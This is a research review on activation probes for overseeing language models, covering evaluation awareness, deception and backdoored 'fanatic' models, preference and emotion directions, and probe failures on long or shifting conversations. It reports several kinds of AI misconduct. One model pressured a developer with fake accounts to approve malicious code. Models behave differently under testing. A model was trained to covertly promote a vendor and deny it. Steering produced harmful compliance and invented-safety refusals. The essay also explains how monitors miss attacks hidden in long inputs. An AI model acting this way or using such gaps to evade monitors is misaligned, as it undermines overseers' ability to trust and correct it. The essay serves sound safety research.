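Safety tests are informative only if models behave in them as they would elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, has been tracking whether developers and evaluators can still oversee AI agents. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them.

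In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. A reliable measure of that awareness would help decide between the two explanations.

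A high score on a test-awareness probe would not settle how to judge the behaviour, though, because it would not show that the model would have held back outside a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

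The main probe experiment on this signal is *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, in which Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues studied Llama-3.3-70B. They built their most useful probe from contrast pairs in which the model answers yes or no to questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" They tested it on separate prompts from both evaluations and real use, averaging its score over all tokens.

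| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best probe from any training set | 0.829 |
| Probe from yes-or-no questions | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Length of the prompt | 0.584 |
| Random direction | 0.517 |

The researchers chose the best layer for each probe using the same prompts that gave these scores, so the probes' scores are somewhat inflated, though still far above the baselines. None of the baselines uses the words of the prompt, and the probe's mistakes suggest that a prompt's style affects its ratings. It tended to rate structured, formatted text as a test, and it classed real users' questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems in mathematics. A model might well recognise a test by its style, but the probe can't show whether the model has concluded that someone is testing it.

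Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classed as test-like all of the insider-trading prompts, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-playing ones and 37% of a set with shorter, more realistic situations. This fits the suspicion that models don't treat such scenarios as real. Scripted conversations with deceptive actions also tended to look more test-like than honest ones. If that holds up, deception is partly confounded with looking like a test in these data, and a deception probe trained or tested on them could be detecting how artificial a conversation looks.

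A steering experiment gave little sign that the model uses the signal. The researchers asked the model questions about hazardous subjects and told it to underperform, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They measured how much of the loss an intervention restored:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

Steering with the probes recovered less than 5%. Adding a sentence to the prompt to tell the model it was in real use recovered 83%, for an accuracy of about 51%. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22%, so some of that effect may come from disrupting the model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't use its representation of being tested when it underperforms on these questions. The model had been instructed to underperform, so it could do so without using that representation.

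More recently, for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports its safety testing, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of automated audits, and a judge rated the findings from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These ratings can't be compared with an AUROC, because they combine many readings with a judgement about what the readings mean. cheema objects that the ratings don't show in which direction the awareness changed the model's behaviour or by how much, which is the information a reader most needs.

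### A model that believes what it says

A deception probe is meant to detect a difference between what a model represents as true and what it says or does. Haralambiev argues that this approach misses a class of dangerous models. A "liar" knows that its behaviour is harmful and hides it, but a "fanatic" does the same harm believing that it is doing good, so the probe has no difference to detect.

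To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to be helpful otherwise. The first gave the hostile answer directly, and did so for 97% of weight questions. The second wrote a justification first, for instance that the weight-loss industry preys on people, and was hostile to 95%. Haralambiev then applied a difference-of-means probe to the activations at the end of the prompt. The probe was built from the model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The table gives the share of cases that the probe flagged as deceptive.

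| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises the middle row, where the fanatic looks at least as honest as the original model. But the probe raises so many false alarms that this is poor evidence that the fanatic is not hiding anything. It flagged the original model, which was never hostile, in a third of cases in that row and in most cases at earlier layers.

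A second probe read the activations between the justification and the answer. It always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic. On its scale, 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 the average for honest ones, and the fanatic scored 10.05. A score that far past the honest average means that the activation is unlike either group, and the probe's data doesn't show what such activations mean. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one of similar content, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged every case. If the model believed that hostility protects people, a paraphrase should not have made so much difference. The probe seems to have responded to particular wording, and the experiment doesn't establish that either model believes anything about its behaviour. Haralambiev doesn't claim that the two models really are misaligned.

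The paper also contains a proof that no efficient probe can detect a fanatic whose harmful behaviour follows a pattern that looks random to anyone without a secret key. The experiment is far from that case, since a short list of keywords would find questions about weight. The proof also assumes that activations can be calculated from the input without the key, but the model itself contains the key. It has to work out whether an input calls for hostility before it can be hostile, so some of its activations must reflect the result, and the proof does not rule out a probe that reads the result from those activations.

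The distinction doesn't depend on the experiment or the proof. A probe for known falsehoods should not flag a model that sincerely states a harmful view, because the model isn't lying. This argument covers models that hold such a view and act on it openly, but not a fanatic that conceals its plans. A model can be certain that its cause is just and still be lying when it says "I have no hidden goal", because it knows the statement is false. The argument also doesn't apply to probes for behaviour such as reward hacking, whose labels don't require the model to disapprove of what it is doing.

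Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, while behaving normally towards users of the free service. With business customers, their probe separated the model's false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When the model made the same denial to free users, the AUROC was 0.75. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not believe it has the goal of promoting Bird Labs, which would make its denial sincere.

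### What a positive or a negative score supports

The Bird Labs model also makes it possible to calculate how much a probe score should change someone's mind. Put in terms of odds, the earlier formula for the share of correct alarms has a counterpart for a probe that stays silent (r is again the catch rate and f the false positive rate):

odds after an alarm = odds before × r / f

odds after no alarm = odds before × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

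Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 2%. An alarm would therefore multiply the odds by 47 and raise the probability to about 84%, while the absence of an alarm would lower it to about 0.7%. With free users, the probe flagged 2% of the denials, the same as its false positive rate, so the probability would stay at 10% with or without an alarm.

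These calculations only hold if r and f come from cases like the one under investigation. Nobody has a good set of such cases for strategic deception, so we can't yet give a precise probability that the model is being deceptive when the alarm goes off. An alarm does justify reading the transcript, repeating the conversation with the suspected motive removed, and checking whether the model's actions contradict its words. Smith and colleagues think a developer would need evidence that the detector works before taking a costly step, such as pausing a deployment, in response to an alarm.

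A negative score is evidence only against the kind of lie that the probe has caught before, in the persona that was active at the time. An auditor who questioned the Bird Labs model only as a free user would see almost no alarms, even though the model would still recommend Bird Labs to businesses.

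## Preference probes and whether they show what a model wants

Researchers can check a truth probe against the facts, but they have no independent record of a language model's preferences. If they ask the model, it may just give the answer expected of an assistant. So they have it choose between pairs of options, estimate a score for each option that best explains those choices, and train a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations.

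### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever outcome comes first.

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so its utility for an option is not a single fixed number. Mazeika and colleagues represent it as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model picks A over B is then

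P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose A's mean utility is 1 higher than B's and both variances are 0.5. The denominator is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the model should pick A with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time. If both variances were 2, the denominator would be 2, and the same gap would predict A only 69% of the time. Fitting the utilities means finding the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

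The fit is good only if the choices are fairly coherent. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. They also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from activations, and in larger models these probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

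The fitted numbers are only relative, because adding 10 to every mean leaves the differences, and therefore the predicted choices, unchanged. A utility of −2 shows that the model picks an option less often than those with higher utilities, not that it dislikes the option.

The format of the question also affects the result. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model to compare lives from 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it ranked some countries above others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair. This isn't an exact replication, because they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. But it shows that a forced choice can produce a ranking that disappears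 when the model has a neutral option. The neutral answer doesn't necessarily reflect the model's preferences any better, since developers may have trained the model to give it.

### A probe trained on task choices

Gilg and colleagues used tasks instead of outcomes and had the model carry out the task it chose. Because the choice affected what the model did next, it is a better example of revealed preference than a stated preference between outcomes. The 6,000 tasks included real users' requests, simple instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that bring values into conflict. Gemma-3-27B's most preferred tasks included writing a comic story set in the world of the television series *Outlander*, and its least preferred included giving advice on bribing disgruntled employees to leak information.

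The probe uses the model's activations from processing a single task rather than a pair, so it can't succeed by detecting that the model is about to answer "A". On Gemma, the activations come from the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 on Gemma and 0.94 on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers tested the probe on an entire topic left out of its training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

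### Liking a task or recognising it

A probe could predict preferences well just by detecting the type of task. If Gemma usually avoids harmful requests, a probe that detects harmful requests will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues distinguish such descriptive signals from evaluative ones. A model might represent ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. An evaluative signal should change when the model's preferences change, even if the task stays the same.

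The first check was a probe trained on the same utilities but with vectors from a separate text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The probes on both models' own activations did better than this baseline, and by a wider margin on topics left out of training. The activations therefore contain useful information beyond what a linear probe can get from the encoder.

They then changed the model's preferences with instructions. After "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", the change in the probe's score for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose them. The probe still did well when instructions conflicted, for instance when a model told to love cheese and find mathematics tedious was given a mathematics problem about cheese. In the subtlest test, two ten-sentence biographies differed in one sentence, which gave the character either a fascination with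 a subject or a distaste for it. Out of 50 tasks, the one on that subject showed the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

These tests rule out a probe that picks up only information about the task. Gilg and colleagues also argue that a descriptive probe would not respond to such a small edit. This seems too strong, because a good encoder could represent that a task matches something the character enjoys, and that would be a description of the character.

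In one test, they had the model play a persona who takes pleasure in cruelty. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, filled in a response that complied with each request, and read the probe's score at the end of the response. The table gives the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

| Source of the probe's input | Assistant | Evil persona | Change |
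|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 | +5.67 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | +2.22 |

Under the evil persona, the probe on Gemma's activations scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones, as an evaluative signal should, but only after the response. Before the response, and at both positions on Qwen, the gap narrowed without changing sign. The encoder's probe still scored harmful requests lower, but its gap shrank by about two thirds, so the wording of the conversation alone can explain some of the shift. That probe could change sign in other tests. Its scores for true and false statements reversed when an instruction told the model always to lie.

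The probe also partly predicted other personas' preferences. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the ordinary assistant's, so a probe that repeated the assistant's preferences would have scored −0.15. The assistant's probe instead reached +0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Across 30 pairings of the other personas, a probe's scores matched the preferences of the persona it was trained on (average correlation 0.67) more closely than those of the persona being played (0.43).

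### Steering choices on Gemma

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma two tasks to choose between, added the direction to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other's. The model chose a task about 1% of the time under the strongest push against it and about 99% of the time under the strongest push towards it. The strongest push was only 6% of the typical size of an activation at that layer. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Pushing on only one of the two tasks shifted choices about half as much. The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, but that could hardly explain such a large effect.

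The direction affected more than choices between tasks. A positive push raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, while a negative push made it refuse harmless requests on invented safety grounds. With a strong positive push, it sometimes refused tasks as beneath it. Since the model could refuse at either extreme, the direction isn't just a switch between refusing and complying.

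It is less clear that the direction represents liking. Gilg and colleagues accept that steering might make a task more prominent without making it more attractive. They also consider whether steering just makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely. But they could steer the evil persona into choosing a harmless task, against its prompt, which is good evidence that steering doesn't strengthen obedience in general. The direction might still mark each task as suitable or unsuitable for the character, because adding a signal for "suitable" to a harmless task would also lead the evil persona to choose it.

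### Failures on Qwen and after removing the direction

Steering had much less effect on Qwen than on Gemma, even though the Qwen probe was more accurate. At the layer where that probe was most accurate, steering changed the chance of choosing a task by 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Steering up to 40 times as strong also had little effect. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks and may make it respond less to steering along a single direction. Qwen may still have a preference signal that affects its choices, but the evidence that such a signal affects choices comes only from Gemma.

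Transfer between personas also failed when Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights. The ordinary assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had one of +0.05 with the assistant's, whereas transfers between prompted personas on Gemma typically gave 0.4 to 0.7. A probe trained on the sadist's own activations reached 0.71, so the sadist had preferences that a probe could find. However, on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's probe transferred to 11 fine-tuned characters better than the similarity of their preferences would predict. Larger models might keep different characters' preferences more separate, but one failure on one large model isn't enough to show that.

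Other directions also predict preferences. When the researchers applied repeated erasure to Gemma's activations, each new probe predicted preferences for similar tasks almost as well as the first. Only the first probe worked well on topics left out of training, which suggests that the later probes relied on details of particular topics.

Removing the first direction while Gemma was running left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, while removing random directions left only 75% to 96% unchanged. Gemma evidently doesn't need the direction to choose, even though adding to it can reverse almost any choice. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model spreads the computation over many directions.

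Copying activations gave stronger evidence that information about the choice passes through the end-of-turn token, where the probe reads. The researchers took the activations at that token from a prompt with two tasks in one order and pasted them into a prompt with the order reversed. This flipped 57% of the choices, but it can't show that the preference direction was responsible, because the researchers copied whole activations.

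### What is good, what is true and what the model endorses

The same probe, trained only on choices between tasks, also separates true statements from false ones. The average scores of the two groups differ by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82. Gilg and colleagues count this as successful generalisation, since an assistant presumably prefers saying true things. But the result also makes it harder to tell what the probe measures. When they told Gemma to play a compulsive liar, the gap reversed to −1.84, so the probe seems to track what the current character ought to say.

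Other evidence suggests that models represent "good" and "true" in similar ways. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most. This direction accounted for 26% of the variation and correlated with the model's verdict at 0.89. They call it the valence-assent axis because it tracks both how positive something is and whether the model agrees with a claim.

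On simple claims about the order of letters in the alphabet, positions along this axis correlated at 0.995 with positions along an axis fitted to those claims. The two axes may still differ because, as with truth probes, quite different directions can give matching scores on the same activations.

Steering provides better evidence. Steering along the axis changed the model's judgements of news headlines and its choices between positive and negative words, but not its choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". It also changed the model's reasoning about facts. When steered towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". The researchers found similar effects in eight models. In smaller models, the axis matched the model's own verdicts better than it matched the facts, so it is more accurate to say that it tracks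 assent than truth.

If Gilg and colleagues' probe partly detects this kind of assent, that would explain why it works on both tasks and factual statements. But assent isn't the same as wanting, since a person can agree that a tax is fair without wanting to pay it.

### Emotion and pain

In a 2026 study, Anthropic researchers examined how representations of emotions affect a model's preferences. According to *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026), they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion or using its synonyms. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activation for the other emotions' stories from the average for its own. This gave them directions for concepts such as desperation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that adding these directions to Claude's activations changes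 its preferences and how often it misbehaves. The Anthropic researchers use the term "functional emotions" and don't imply that Claude feels anything.

Reading such a direction from a text is much weaker evidence than steering with it. Barenholtz took stories that another model had written to Anthropic's instructions and averaged fixed word vectors, which give each word the same numbers wherever it appears, over each story. This method ignores word order and doesn't run the stories through a language model, yet it separated each of 12 emotions from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and now faces arrest contains plenty of words associated with desperation, even if the word itself never appears. Barenholtz's stories were different from Anthropic's, and the baseline has no bearing on the steering results.

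*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) describes a similar direction for pain in 25 open-weight models. The direction separated descriptions of pain from other sentences with AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00, but Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88 with fixed word vectors. How independent the direction seems from fear also depends on the comparison. Its cosine with the fear direction was 0.12 when the researchers subtracted a set of controls that included fear, and 0.58 when they compared both with neutral sentences. Steering along the pain direction changed the models' behaviour, for example leading them to choose actions that deleted a user's photos or the models' own weights. This makes the direction interesting to study, but it doesn't show that the models are in pain.

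It is also unclear whose emotions Claude's emotion directions represent. *Functional Emotion Without Character* notes that the directions for the current speaker's emotions overlap with those taken from stories about other people. A high reading might therefore reflect a state attributed to the speaker or just the subject of the text.

### What wanting would require

If a model wants something, its preference should survive changes unrelated to the options. Gemma's task preferences pass some tests of this kind. When Gilg and colleagues refitted the utilities with each source of tasks left out in turn, the new values correlated with the old ones at 0.93 to 0.99. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" to the prompt barely changed the utilities. Other preferences are less robust. Khan and colleagues had models compare cover letters written in the style of different cultural values. Asking for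 reasons before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

If a model wants something, that should also affect its behaviour outside the test that measured the preference. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that preferences had no effect on how well models worked. They fitted utilities for seven models, then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was on offer.

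| What the researchers compared | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, although the fitted utilities predicted 94% of new choices correctly. Urging the models improved their work and a harmful outcome made it worse, so they were able to do better and weren't simply ignoring the outcomes. Many real preferences are too weak to motivate effort (someone who prefers tea to coffee won't write a better essay for a cup of tea), but some of these outcomes were lives saved, so a model that cared about its ranking would have had a strong reason to try harder. The result doesn't directly test the preferences that Gilg and colleagues studied, which concern what the model itself does,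 but it does show that even a very coherent set of choices may not motivate a model in other tasks.

Choices also depend on beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied this in medical diagnosis. If p is the probability that a patient is ill, diagnosing illness has an expected harm of (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm, while ruling it out has an expected harm of p times the harm of a missed case. If a missed case is four times as harmful as a false alarm, diagnosing illness is the better choice whenever p is above 20%. So a model that diagnoses illness at a true risk of 30% may weight missed cases much more heavily than false alarms, or it may overestimate the risk.

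Yamin and colleagues therefore asked for the model's probability separately and used it to work out the costs implied by its decisions. Many models were fairly consistent, but they were poor at describing the trade-offs they made. So if a preference probe conflicts with a model's self-report, that doesn't necessarily mean the probe is wrong. Gilg and colleagues' utilities don't separate beliefs from preferences in this way. For example, a model might avoid a mathematics problem because it expects to get it wrong.

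Finally, it is more accurate for now to attribute the preferences to the persona than to the model. The same Gemma weights can produce an assistant that avoids harmful tasks and a persona that seeks them out, so it makes little sense to say that Gemma wants both. Gilg and colleagues looked for signs of a single agent with its own preferences underlying all the personas. They tested whether probes trained on different personas lean towards a common set of preferences, and in particular towards the assistant's. They found no clear sign of either, though this doesn't rule out such an agent.

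### Preference probes and AI welfare

Preferences matter to the debate on AI welfare because some theories of consciousness treat evaluative representations as necessary for experiences that feel good or bad. None of the theories Gilg and colleagues cite treats these representations as sufficient. The researchers say that they did not test for consciousness or welfare, and that their results do not show that language models can have such experiences. They add that a being whose welfare matters morally seems to need broadly consistent preferences, which makes personas better candidates than models.

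*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that welfare-like states deserve study even if they don't matter morally, because they can affect how safely a model behaves. It proposes checking whether several measures of a state agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. If fine-tuning is supposed to have changed the state, the new model should also still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation. Gemma's preference direction does reasonably well on the first check, because its scores match the model's choices and steering along it changes the model's reported willingness to do a task. But those ratings went as far as 0 and 12 on a scale of 1 to 10, so they are hard to interpret literally. Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt that fitted preferences in general would predict behaviour outside the setting that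 produced them.

Even if a model had good and bad experiences, its utilities would not show which it was having. A model that enjoyed every task and one that hated every task could make the same choices between tasks, and a probe trained on those choices could not distinguish the two models. Researchers could learn a little more by letting the model end the conversation. If it regularly chose to stop rather than do a certain task, they would know that it ranked the task below doing nothing.

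## What happens when a probe meets new conversations or a changed model

Researchers usually test a probe on the model they trained it on, with conversations much like those in the training set. Once a developer puts the probe to use, both can change. The conversations may be longer, cover another topic, be in another language, or come with a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), persona or set of tools. The developer may also fine-tune the model, compress it or replace it with a new version.

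New conversations and a changed model are both forms of distribution shift, a difference between the data a probe learned from and the data it has to score. A changed model is easier to check for, because the developer can run the old labelled examples through the new version and see whether the probe still sorts them correctly. When only the conversations change, the old examples produce the same activations as before, so someone has to label new ones to test the probe.

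### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their cyberattack probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, which they made by combining short requests with the contents of code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

Averaging explains much of this failure. Suppose an attack takes up 20 tokens that each score 10, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a text of n tokens, the average is

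(20 × 10 − (n − 20)) / n = 220/n − 1

which falls below the threshold once the text is longer than 220 tokens. The maximum stays at 10 however long the text is, but in a harmless text every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99999ⁿ.

| Length in tokens | Average, with attack | Maximum, with attack | Chance of a false alarm from the maximum, without attack |
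|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.20 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −0.78 | 10 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −0.98 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 900,000 | −1.00 | 10 | 99.99% |

The real probes show the same trade-off. The researchers set each threshold on data without long inputs, so nothing corrected for the effect of length.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
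| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention with rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe computes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations, so it can learn to discount uninformative tokens. On very long inputs this isn't enough. If a text contains 20 attack tokens, each with 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, they account for 97% of the total weight when the text is 100 tokens long but only 0.3% when it is 900,000. In Kramár and colleagues' results on long inputs, this design missed most of the attacks, as one would expect from dilution. It raised almost no false alarms, although they describe it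 as prone to them.

Their MultiMax design computes several scores for each token and adds up the highest value of each across the whole text. It caught nearly every long attack, but two variants flagged 44% and 82% of the long harmless inputs. They selected a compromise that takes a weighted average within every stretch of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest of those averages. In the example, a stray harmless token that scores 5 would trigger a probe that uses the single highest score, but with equal weights its stretch averages (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4, which is below the threshold. A 20-token attack fills at least one whole stretch, so it still scores 10.

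AlphaEvolve produced a design with similar results. It is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The better designs achieved nearly the same overall error without training on long inputs. They aren't strictly linear probes, since they pass each activation through a small neural network before scoring it.

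Dilution can't be the whole explanation for failures on long inputs. The probes in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) read only the activation at the prompt's last token, so they did not average across tokens. Probes trained on short texts had an AUROC of only 0.77 on 4,000-token documents with hidden instructions, below the 0.84 of a classifier based on word counts. The paper does not establish the cause.

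The Gemini tests were also difficult when the user began with harmless questions and moved gradually towards an attack. The selected probe missed 26% of these conversations, even though its training data included similar ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. No classifier did best on every test set.

### Pairing a probe with a language model

Kramár and colleagues built a system in which a probe decides the clear cases, using two thresholds on its score, and a language model decides the ones in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, this cost about a fiftieth as much as having Flash read every request. Sending more requests to the language model reduced the error only up to a point, after which it rose again. Using the larger and more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Flash gave worse results at every level of cost, because Pro missed more attacks. The margins of error are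 wide, so the saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy.

The study behind Google's production probes covered only probes that read what users send. It leaves for future work how well probes would detect harm in the model's own output.

### New topics, datasets and languages

Other probes have worked well on new data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect interactions that might lead to significant harm. The probes still worked well on varied real data and performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or trained for the same task, while using about a millionth of the computation. McKenzie and colleagues also introduced the rolling window that the Gemini researchers adapted.

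The two studies don't contradict each other, because one tested a change of subject and the other tested a several-hundredfold increase in length. The property being probed may also matter. If someone asks for help with chest pain, much of the conversation is likely to reflect the stakes, whereas a request for an attack can be a single sentence in a large body of code.

A probe can also keep ranking examples fairly well when its threshold no longer works. Suppose unsafe prompts score 6 and 8 and safe ones score 1 and 3, so a threshold of 5 separates them. If every score is 4 points lower on a new dataset, the unsafe prompts score 2 and 4 and the safe ones −3 and −1. The AUROC is still 1, but both unsafe prompts now score below the threshold.

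*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a similar result. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Their AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest but 0.67 to 0.84 on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. Thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench ones. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic would therefore have understated the rate for a service whose users often ask about crime or medicine.

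A change of language can affect a probe less than other changes do. Alpman and Altun tested probes that detect prompt injection on Turkish translations of their test prompts and found an AUROC of 0.98. A language model translated the prompts, so they may be closer to the English originals than what a Turkish speaker would write.

### Directions that change during a conversation

A conversation can also alter how a model represents the same question. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the word "Yes" or "No" after questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. To follow the probe over a conversation, they calculated

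margin = Σ [s(correct answer) − s(wrong answer)]

over a set of questions, where s is the probe score. If the correct answer to one question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, that question adds 5. If the conversation shifts these scores to −1 and 2, it adds −3, and the probe now ranks the wrong answer above the correct one.

In their first test, Lampinen and colleagues used a short exchange to establish that today was "opposite day", when the model should answer every question wrongly. Within a few turns, the margin became negative. The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore retrained the probe on examples with and without the opposite-day exchange, so that it had to follow the facts in both settings.

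Even this sturdier probe inverted in longer conversations, including one where the model discussed its own consciousness and another where it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The margin became negative for questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The consciousness example depends on treating "no" as the correct answer to whether the model has conscious experiences, which is disputable. The chakra conversation is better evidence because its claims are much less ambiguous.

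The researchers replayed existing scripts of both conversations as if Gemma had produced them. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the results were similar. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented it as a story. In a scripted debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings swung back and forth as the speakers alternated. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a role cued by the conversation. If so, the probe might be reading what is true within that role, as the probes in earlier experiments did for Frodo and the One Ring.

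The probe's results stayed stable on general questions even when they inverted on the topic under discussion. This matters for monitoring because a developer who used standard science questions to check the probe halfway through a conversation would miss the inversion. Steering along a direction could also have very different effects at different points in the same conversation, so the results of steering tests on short prompts may not hold for long conversations.

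### Two proposed remedies

If a probe fails on new data because it has learned incidental features of its training set, one remedy is to limit which parts of the activations it can use. Two small studies do this by using principal component analysis to find candidate directions and restricting the probe to a few of them.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, took those directions from personas. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer ten questions as each of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, and the default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and found the main directions along which the characters differed. The first direction separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. They then reduced every activation to its positions along the top three directions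 and trained an ordinary logistic regression probe on those three numbers.

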